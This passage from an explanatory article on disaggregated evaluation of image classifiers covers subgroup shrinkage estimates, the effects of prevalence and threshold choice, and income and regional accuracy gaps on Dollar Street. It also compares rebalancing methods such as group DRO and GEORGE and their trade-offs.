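where k = n / (n + s² / t²). Here s² is the variance of the result on a single image, which is 0.09 at 90% accuracy, and t is the standard deviation of the true recalls across subgroups. If t is 5 points, k is n / (n + 36). A subgroup with an observed recall of 0.81 on 50 images and an overall recall of 0.90 then gets an estimate of 0.85. With 500 images the estimate would be 0.82, because the subgroup's own result counts for more.

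*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) extends this to subgroups defined by several properties. The method includes an effect for each property and one for their combination, so an estimate for charcoal stoves in Nepal could draw on both charcoal stoves elsewhere and other stoves in Nepal. It determines from the data how much to pool. In tests on speech recognition and tabular data, it was always competitive with earlier methods and sometimes much more accurate. Adding results from other users of the model being evaluated improved the estimates further. Users need to share only group averages, counts and an estimate of the variance, so hospitals that use the same classifier could pool their results without sharing X-rays.

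Clinical trials have the same difficulties. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) describes how people tend to read too much into the most extreme subgroup results. It also cites evidence from pairs of identical trials that pooling can predict treatment effects better than separate estimates.

Pooling can also hide the failure an audit is meant to find. If a classifier recognises six of ten charcoal stoves, the formula above turns a recall of 0.60 into an estimate of 0.83. Khodak and colleagues judge their method by its average error over all groups, which can fall even if the estimate for one unusual group gets worse. A report should therefore give the original counts beside any pooled estimate.

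### Prevalence, shared negatives and thresholds

Two subgroups can have different scores for reasons unrelated to how well the classifier recognises them. When a subgroup includes images from both classes, such as X-rays of older patients with and without a disease, accuracy depends on how common the disease is:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95% for both younger and older patients. If 10% of the younger patients and 50% of the older patients have the disease, its accuracy is 92.5% for the younger patients and 82.5% for the older ones. Its balanced accuracy is 82.5% for both groups.

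Prevalence affects positive predictive value even more. In this example, positive predictive value is 0.61 for younger patients and 0.93 for older ones. Prevalence may also explain part of the gap in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' audit of collapsed lungs, where positive predictive value was 0.90 with a chest drain and 0.60 without. Suppose they compared both subgroups with the same images of patients without a collapsed lung, and the network detected the same fraction of cases in each subgroup. With four drained cases for every undrained one, a positive predictive value of 0.90 for the drained cases would imply 0.69 for the undrained ones, because there were fewer of them.

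Brabec and colleagues (2020) point out that test sets often have a different prevalence from the images a classifier is used on. Sensitivity and specificity carry over to a new setting more easily, although they also change if the mix of mild and severe cases changes. For a fixed classifier, AUC does not depend on prevalence. In an experiment by Botía (2025), however, AUC changed in the opposite direction from accuracy and F1 as the smaller class became more common. Botía probably trained a new classifier at each proportion, so the classifiers may have differed in ability.

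AUC has a different problem. It compares images in the class with images outside it (the negatives), and the choice of negatives can create or remove a gap between subgroups. An analyst can use the same negatives for every subgroup or only those that share the subgroup's property. Suppose a classifier's scores for images of chests with neither a drain nor a collapse are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A collapse raises the score by 1.5 on average, and a drain raises it by 1 with or without a collapse.

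| Collapsed lungs | Negatives | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain | With a drain | 0.86 |
| Without a drain | Without a drain | 0.86 |
| With a drain | Without a drain | 0.96 |
| Without a drain | With a drain | 0.64 |

Comparing positives with negatives from the same subgroup gives no gap, which may be why the MedCLIP study found only a small one. Comparing both subgroups' positives with only undrained negatives gives a gap of 10 points, because the comparison then includes the drain's effect on how patients are ranked.

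Equal AUCs also don't guarantee equal results at a single threshold. If the threshold gives false alarms on 10% of patients with neither a drain nor a collapse, the classifier in this example detects 89% of collapses in patients with a drain but only 59% in patients without one. It also gives false alarms on 39% of patients who have a drain but no collapse. A separate threshold for each subgroup could correct the imbalance, but only if the hospital knows which patients have drains.

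Subgroups may also contain different proportions of difficult cases. Suppose that a classifier detects 95% of large collapses and 70% of small ones, with or without a drain. If 80% of drained collapses and 40% of undrained ones are large, sensitivity is 90% for drained collapses and 80% for undrained ones. Weighting the images so that both subgroups have the same mix of sizes would remove this gap, but the classifier would still miss a larger share of collapses in undrained patients, so a report should include the unweighted figures as well. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) recommends this kind of weighting, along with an explicit statement of the analyst's causal assumptions. It also warns that comparisons can be invalid if the way people entered the data set differs between groups.

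### A minimum report for one class

Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, argue that evaluators should document their choices, because those choices affect both the results and the conclusions that others can draw. For a single class, the main results can fit in a small table. Here are the stoves again, with invented training figures:

| Subgroup | Training images | Different stoves in training | Correct / tested | Recall (95% interval) |
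|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 7,000 | 5,200 | 672 / 700 | 96% (94–97%) |
| Electric | 2,500 | 1,900 | 230 / 250 | 92% (88–95%) |
| Charcoal | 500 | 60 | 30 / 50 | 60% (46–72%) |

Charcoal stoves make up 5% of the training images but less than 1% of the stoves photographed, so counting only images would overstate how well the training set covers them. The intervals assume that each test photograph shows a different stove.

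The text with the table should state:

- who defined and labelled the subgroups, and whether they did so before seeing the classifier's errors
- the class recall and the unweighted mean over subgroups (93.2% and 82.7% here)
- the threshold, how the developers chose it, and the rate of false alarms at that threshold
- which negatives they used, if they report AUC or positive predictive value
- how many subgroups they compared, and whether the weakest one was still weak on new images
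- how the proportions in the test set differ from those expected in use

Subgroups with very few test images belong in the table too. Lum and colleagues warn that leaving small groups out of an analysis can marginalise them further. If a test set contains only four wood-burning stoves and the classifier recognises three, the table can report "3 / 4" with an interval of 30% to 95%, so readers can see that the classifier's accuracy on these stoves is still very uncertain.

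## Do larger models or rebalanced training close the gaps?

Larger models recognise more household objects in both rich and poor homes, but in recent tests the accuracy gap between the richest and poorest homes is still about 30 percentage points. Rebalanced training, which gives rare subgroups more influence on the network, can close most of a gap that comes from a spurious feature. It helps less with subgroups that are simply rare or hard to recognise, and it usually lowers accuracy somewhat elsewhere.

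### Better accuracy can come with a wider gap

Suppose an old classifier recognises 30% of objects in poor homes and 60% in rich ones, and a new one recognises 45% and 80%. The new classifier is more accurate for both groups, but the difference has grown from 30 points to 35. Ratios give conflicting results. The ratio of accuracy in rich homes to accuracy in poor ones has fallen from 2 to 1.8, which suggests the gap has narrowed, but the ratio of the error rate in poor homes to the rate in rich ones has risen from 1.75 to 2.75, which suggests it has widened.

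In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) compared 98 models, from early ImageNet networks to CLIP models trained on 2 billion captioned images. For each test collection, they fitted a straight line relating the models' accuracy on it to their accuracy on ImageNet. A 1-point gain on ImageNet corresponded to an average gain of 1.4 points on three standard robustness tests, which use sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual poses, but only 0.53 points on Dollar Street.

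Accuracy on Dollar Street photographs from Europe rose almost twice as fast as accuracy on those from Africa, so the gap between the two regions widened as models improved, more than tripling between the weakest and the best. The tripling overstates the trend, because a very weak model recognises little from any region and so its gap is small. The average gap was 14.5 points among ResNets and 17.0 for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, the corresponding gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points, and accuracy rose at similar rates in all regions.

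Richards and colleagues also retrained only the last layer of a network on more representative photographs, and in these early experiments the regional gap shrank by more than two-thirds on both collections. The embeddings must already have contained much of the information needed to recognise the objects, as they did for the missing kinds of object in BREEDS.

### Model size and household income

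Google DeepMind's SigLIP 2 models, released in 2025, allow a more recent comparison. Like CLIP, they match photographs to class names without further training. The table shows four model sizes at the same image resolution. The last column shows the largest difference in Dollar Street accuracy between income groups, in percentage points.

| Parameters in the image network | ImageNet accuracy | Dollar Street accuracy | Income gap |
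|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 79.1% | 54.2% | 29.7 |
| 303 million | 82.5% | 55.2% | 31.1 |
| 400 million | 83.4% | 55.8% | 28.4 |
| 1 billion | 84.5% | 56.9% | 28.1 |

A network almost 12 times as large scored 2.7 points higher on Dollar Street, and its income gap was 1.6 points narrower. Across all the versions in *SigLIP 2*, including those using lower- or higher-resolution images, Dollar Street accuracy ranged from 50.5% to 57.2% and the income gap from 33.3 points to 28.1. ImageNet accuracy rose by 11 points over the same range, so each point gained on ImageNet came with about 0.6 points on Dollar Street, close to the rate in the older models.

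The models in the table differ in more than size. The smallest had an extra stage of training on images that a larger model helped to select, which probably made results look more similar across sizes. Comparing each model with its predecessor of the same size and resolution partly avoids this problem. At 303 million parameters, the newer model raised Dollar Street accuracy from 52.1% to 55.2% but reduced the income gap only from 32.0 points to 31.1.

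Dollar Street's labels could keep the gap open however large models become. For example, the dataset labels a clay pot as a refrigerator, and a better model is no more likely to predict that label. GeoDE, by contrast, leaves little room for a gap to show, because the best SigLIP 2 model scores 95.7% on it.

*STAMP* (September 2026) tested 27 ImageNet networks on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs. It ranks networks by a score that uses no images from the test collection:

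score = 1 − (mean squared difference between outputs for two images of one class / mean squared difference between outputs for images of different classes)

A score near 1 means that the network gives nearly the same output for any two images of a class. Networks with higher scores were more accurate on Dollar Street (rank correlation 0.94), but they also tended to have larger income gaps (0.75). Relative to accuracy, their gaps tended to be smaller (−0.38). With 27 networks, that last correlation falls just short of statistical significance, but this isn't evidence that the relative gap stayed the same.

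The score doesn't measure network size, so the result doesn't show that enlarging a network widens the gap. The photographs also leave out the poorest homes in the full collection, covering only those with monthly incomes between $210 and $1,841.

All these models choose from a fixed list of class names. Chat models that answer written questions about an image could behave differently, but the two medical ones described earlier still did worst on the darkest skin type.

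### Filtering web images by language

Developers of vision-language models often keep only web images with English captions, which removes many photographs from countries where people write in other languages. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) points out that automatic quality filters may also favour English captions if the filters are biased towards English. To counter this, it translates all the captions in a collection of 128 million images before filtering.

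*No Filter*, a Google DeepMind paper, measured the effect of an English-only filter. The researchers trained three models of the same design on each of three versions of a web collection, using 10 billion image-caption pairs each time, and averaged the results for each version. The first version had only English captions, the second had images from around the world with their original captions, and the third had the same images as the second with the captions translated into English.

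| Test | English only | Worldwide, original captions | Worldwide, translated captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

With English-only training, accuracy was 29.9% for homes with incomes up to $200 a month and 62.4% for those above $1,998, a gap of 32.5 points. Training with translated worldwide captions narrowed the gap to 27.4 points. This 5.1-point change is larger than any produced by increasing model size in the SigLIP 2 table, and it came only from the choice of training images and captions.

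The second and third versions contain the same images, but most of the gain on Dollar Street appeared only after translation, so wider coverage of the world was not enough by itself. A model can apparently learn what a charcoal stove looks like from a photograph with a Swahili caption and still fail to connect it with the English word "stove" in the test.

The training budget was fixed, so each added pair replaced an English one. Accuracy on Dollar Street photographs fell for North America and Europe and rose most for regions such as Africa and South America, so the gap narrowed partly because accuracy fell where it had been highest. *No Filter* also describes a way to avoid most of this decline. Models trained first on worldwide data and then briefly on English data matched or exceeded the English-only models on ImageNet and kept an advantage on the more diverse tests. Models trained in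 the reverse order did not catch up on those tests. The images used early in training seem to have a lasting effect on what a network's embeddings can distinguish.

SigLIP 2 followed this work by taking 10% of its training pairs from non-English pages. That is a much smaller change than removing the filter, which may be why the model's income gap stayed close to its predecessor's.

### Copying and discarding images

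Developers can also rebalance the images they already have. Oversampling copies images of rare subgroups, and undersampling discards images of common ones. Both need subgroup labels.

In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried larger models and rebalanced training on a version of Waterbirds that they made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. The four combinations of bird and background had 6,404, 1,444, 1,124 and 28 of the 9,000 training images. Worst-group accuracy was 37.6% without rebalancing and 36.6% when they copied images until every subgroup had 6,404.

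Discarding images until every subgroup had 28 worked far better, although it left only 112 of the 9,000 images. The paper reports a worst-group accuracy of 83.7% and an average accuracy over the subgroups of 77.7%. The worst subgroup's accuracy cannot be higher than the average, so at least one figure is wrong, and the two may be swapped. Either figure would be more than double the original worst-group accuracy.

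Discarding common images worked and copying rare ones failed, even though both used the same 28 rare images. This is the pattern expected when a network relies on a shortcut and memorises the exceptions.

### Training for the worst subgroup

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, changes what training minimises instead of changing the images. Sagawa, Koh, Hashimoto and Liang introduced the neural network version in 2019. If L₁ to Lₖ are the mean losses on the k subgroups, then

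group DRO loss = the largest of L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ

The training program keeps a weight for each subgroup. At each step, it raises the weights of subgroups with relatively high losses, then adjusts the network to reduce the weighted total loss.

Suppose that gas stoves make up 70% of a class, electric stoves 25% and charcoal stoves 5%, with losses of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.90. A change to the network would make these losses 0.15, 0.25 and 0.60. This would raise the average loss over the class from 0.165 to 0.198 but lower the largest loss from 0.90 to 0.60, so group DRO would make the change and average-loss training would not.

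Group DRO, like giving extra weight to rare images, has little effect on a network that fits every training image, so it works best with early stopping or a strong penalty on the size of the network's weights.

### Rebalancing without subgroup labels

GEORGE, the method in *No Subclass Left Behind*, estimates the subgroups before applying group DRO:

1. Train a network on the class labels with average loss.
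2. Compress the network's embeddings of the training images, and divide each class into clusters.
3. Train a new network with group DRO, treating each cluster as a subgroup.
4. Keep the version of the network with the best accuracy on its worst cluster in a separate validation set.

Ordinary clustering often missed small clusters, so Sohoni and colleagues split the data more finely and then removed clusters that seemed to be artefacts. They also argue that clustering can work because an accuracy gap implies at least some separation between the subgroups' embeddings. That separation may still be too slight for clustering to find, as it was for worn joints in the MURA X-rays.

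*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) makes the division of classes into subgroups part of the classifier. The method first trains a network with one output for each class. It then splits each class into an "easy" branch, for images the network classified correctly, and a "hard" branch, for those it got wrong. The network is retrained with a separate output for each branch, and the process can repeat once more. For a new image, the highest-scoring output gives both the class and the branch, which shows whether the image resembles those the network first got wrong.

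This works best if the first network's errors consist mainly of one subgroup. Suppose that a spurious feature matches the class in a fraction ρ of the images, and that the network follows this feature except in a fraction ε of cases. Then

share of errors from images where the feature misleads = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

When ρ is 0.95 and ε is 0.02, these images make up 5% of the data but 72% of the errors. The signal is weaker for a subgroup that is rare but does not lack a spurious feature. If the network misclassifies half of a subgroup that makes up 5% of the data, and 4% of the other images, the subgroup accounts for 40% of the errors.

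Garg and colleagues compared their method with others on five datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with overall accuracy in brackets. For skin lesions, it instead gives AUC on benign lesions that needed a biopsy, with overall AUC in brackets.

| Collection | Average loss | GEORGE | Easy and hard branches | Group DRO with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% (97.3%) | 76.2% (95.7%) | 88.0% (92.8%) | 90.7% (92.7%) |
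| CelebA, blond hair | 40.3% (95.7%) | 53.7% (94.6%) | 86.1% (88.4%) | 89.3% (92.8%) |
| Coloured digits | 0.0% (20.1%) | 76.4% (89.5%) | 72.9% (88.4%) | 78.5% (90.6%) |
| Digits with few eights | 93.9% (98.7%) | 95.7% (98.1%) | 93.7% (97.5%) | 96.8% (98.0%) |
| Skin lesions | 0.875 (0.957) | 0.876 (0.927) | 0.880 (0.959) | 0.875 (0.933) |

Gains were largest on the first three datasets, where most images in each class share a spurious feature that the weak subgroup lacks. Many of these figures come from the methods' original papers, where the networks were prepared and tuned differently, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

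GEORGE's modest result on CelebA came from poor clusters. The cluster that best matched the blond men contained 88% of them, but they made up only 14% of its images. Extra weight on that cluster therefore went mostly to other blond people. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered embeddings from a large pretrained network instead, blond men made up 93% of the matching cluster, and worst-group accuracy rose from 53.7% to 87.3%. The pretrained embeddings did worse than the classifier's own on the other datasets, so a developer without subgroup labels would not know in advance which embeddings to use.

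Worst-group accuracy also depends on which version of a network is kept. On Waterbirds, selecting the version by its true worst-group accuracy on the validation set raised the test result of average-loss training from 63.3% to 68.8% without changing the training. For GEORGE, using a validation set with more of the rare subgroups raised the result from 76.2% to 83.3%, still without subgroup labels.

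### Which kinds of imbalance do the methods help with?

Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 image, text and medical datasets. The methods improved worst-group accuracy fairly consistently when the problem was a spurious correlation or a rare class, but made little difference when a subgroup was rare within a common class or absent from the training data.

In the stove example, such methods would help if wood-burning stoves lacked the extractor hood that most stove photographs show, but would do little if the training set merely had few wood-burning stoves. Many of the collections combine several kinds of imbalance, though, so these cases are not fully separate.

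The digit task with few eights is a partial exception. The network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with only about 235 eights in the training set. Group DRO with true group labels roughly halved the worst-group error, so the eights' low weight in training must have contributed to that error, even though the task had no spurious feature like the one in Waterbirds.

The method with easy and hard branches achieved no such gain, although it sent 71% of the eights to the hard branch. It also sent up to 14% of the other digits in the class there, and those digits greatly outnumber the eights. Finding most of a rare subgroup is evidently not enough if the method cannot separate it from other difficult images.

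Yang and colleagues also found that developers without subgroup labels could choose between versions of a network surprisingly well by comparing each version's accuracy on its least accurate class. This criterion is less useful for a small subgroup of a common class, because the subgroup has little effect on the accuracy of the whole class.

### Does the training data need to be exactly balanced?

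Pan and colleagues argue that a training set often doesn't need equal numbers of images from every subgroup. In their mathematical model, an image has two features, one that depends on its class and one that depends on another property, such as the background. Each feature follows a bell curve with one of two centres. A feature's separability, m, is the square of the distance, in standard deviations, from either centre to the midpoint between them.

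The classifier adds the two features together, with a relative weight τ on the background and an offset b that favours one class. It uses the values of τ and b that give the highest accuracy on the training proportions. Its accuracy on a subgroup is then

accuracy = Φ((m₁ ± τm₂ ± b) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The sign before τ is positive if the background is the usual one for the class and negative otherwise. The sign before b depends on the class.

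With balanced data, τ and b are both zero. If both separabilities are 2, every subgroup has an accuracy of Φ(√2), or 0.921. Pan and colleagues calculated the average accuracy over the four subgroups for 117,649 other sets of proportions. A tenth of these had an average of at least 0.918, which is 0.003 below the accuracy with balanced data.

The average hides a larger loss in the worst subgroup. For two equally large classes with the same imbalance in each, the equations give these results:

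| Share of the rarer subgroup in each class | Average over subgroups | Worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| 35% | 0.918 | 0.896 |
| 20% | 0.904 | 0.853 |
| 5% | 0.841 | 0.709 |

At a share of 35%, the average is still 0.918, but the worst subgroup has lost 2.5 points. The common subgroups gain from a small imbalance almost as much as the rare ones lose, so the average barely moves. A developer who cares about the worst subgroup should therefore stay closer to balance than one who looks only at the average.

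The model also leaves out the number of images, so it describes the effects of low weight and spurious features but not of having too few images to learn from.

#### Tests on real networks

Pan and colleagues checked the result by training networks with 343 sets of proportions for each of four datasets. Three were image datasets (the new version of Waterbirds, a similar set of cars on city and country backgrounds, and part of CelebA), and the fourth contained online comments. For each dataset, many unbalanced sets did about as well as the balanced one. On the Waterbirds images, a ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 95.3% with balanced data and between 95.9% and 96.6% with the best tenth of the other sets. A vision transformer, which has a different design, scored 96.1% with balanced data and between 95.8% and 97.3% with those same sets.

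Picking the best tenth of 343 results favours lucky runs. When the researchers repeated the best ResNet-50 runs with three random starting points, the range became 95.4% to 96.5%, so some of the apparent advantage over balanced data disappeared. The results still support the weaker claim that high average accuracy doesn't require exactly balanced data.

The researchers can also use the model to find which change in proportions would raise average accuracy fastest, which is not always a step towards balance. They tested this by adding images to three unbalanced starting sets from each collection. After 15 steps, their method had higher worst-group accuracy than moving directly towards balance in all 12 comparisons, with 80.2% against 69.3% for one CelebA set. For average accuracy, 7 of the 12 differences were statistically significant, with three runs each.

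The paper's experiments used starting sets for which the model predicted a large advantage, and in all three, one class made up at least 86% of the images. The paper acknowledges that the method gives no better guidance than balancing when the classes are equal in size and have the same imbalance within them. The experiments are therefore more useful to someone with a rare class than to someone whose only problem is a rare subgroup in a common class.

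The method also seemed to improve resampling. On Waterbirds, copying images towards its recommended proportions gave a worst-group accuracy of 54.1%, compared with 36.6% for copying to exact balance. Discarding images towards the recommended proportions gave 84.8%. This was higher than discarding to exact balance, but some of the gain may come from keeping about four times as many images (454 instead of 112).

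### What do other subgroups lose?

Overall accuracy fell in most of the cases where rebalancing helped the worst subgroup. On CelebA, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 49 points and lowered overall accuracy by 2.9 points. The overall drop is small only because it is averaged over many more people.

Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training images. At that rate, the test set of 19,962 images would contain about 170 of them, and a gain of 49 points in accuracy on them would correct about 83. A fall of 2.9 points in overall accuracy means a net increase of about 580 errors, so the network must have got about 660 more images of other people wrong, roughly eight for each one corrected.

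Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. Errors about hair colour hardly matter. A hospital might accept eight extra false alarms to detect a collapsed lung in one more untreated patient, but it would not want to miss eight more collapses among patients who already have a drain. Neither worst-group accuracy nor overall accuracy distinguishes false alarms from missed collapses.

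Yang and colleagues found similar conflicts between worst-group accuracy and other measures, including precision on the worst class. A network that labels more men as blond will recognise more of the blond men but also mislabel more men with other hair colours.

Trying to close the gaps does not always lower overall performance. On the skin lesions, GEORGE and group DRO lowered the overall AUC without clearly improving performance on the subgroup that needed biopsies. The method with easy and hard branches did not lower the overall AUC, but it did not clearly improve that subgroup's performance either.

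### Inferring the cause from a remedy

If rebalancing the existing images closes a gap, a shortage of images was not the main cause. The clearest example is the coloured digits, which have five classes. In each class, 99.5% of the training images have the same colour, and each of the other four colours has about 13 images. A network trained on average loss learned to go by colour and got every test image in the worst subgroup wrong. Group DRO reached 78.5% accuracy in the worst subgroup with the same images, so the few exceptions were enough to make the network use the digits' shapes, which it could also learn from the thousands of other images.

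If a remedy fails to close the gap, the result is harder to interpret. The subgroup may be inherently hard to recognise, its labels may be wrong, it may have too few images, or the remedy may have failed for technical reasons. On CelebA, Sohoni and colleagues removed most of the errors on blond men by using better clusters than their first set. If they had tried only the first set, they might have concluded that most of those errors had nothing to do with imbalance.

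Adding new images is a different test because it changes both a subgroup's weight and its coverage. The gains from worldwide web data and from retraining on representative photographs show that the original training data caused part of the regional and income gaps, but not that the number of images was the problem, since the new data also taught the models which words go with which objects. A developer could separate weight from coverage by copying a subgroup's existing images in one training run and adding the same number of new ones in another. Even then, the benefit may depend on how differently the network embeds the subgroup, as Alloula and colleagues found.

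Training larger models on more web data is a different test, because the proportions of the data stay roughly the same. If classifiers had low accuracy on images from poor homes only because the training data had too few images of the objects found there, a much larger collection should eventually narrow the gap. So far the gap has narrowed little, which suggests that the proportions of the data, the captions or the test labels contribute. But this is weak evidence against scarcity, because nobody has counted how many charcoal stoves or clay hearths the larger collections contain.

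The skin lesions come closest to a case where rebalancing has been tried thoroughly and failed. Garg and colleagues report that eight remedies gave AUCs from 0.827 to 0.880 on the benign lesions that needed a biopsy, compared with 0.875 for average-loss training. The best remedy's gain is within the normal variation between runs. These lesions were not rare, and they were hard for doctors too. More images of them might still help, but improving accuracy much may require a different kind of information, such as the patient's history or an earlier photograph of the same lesion.
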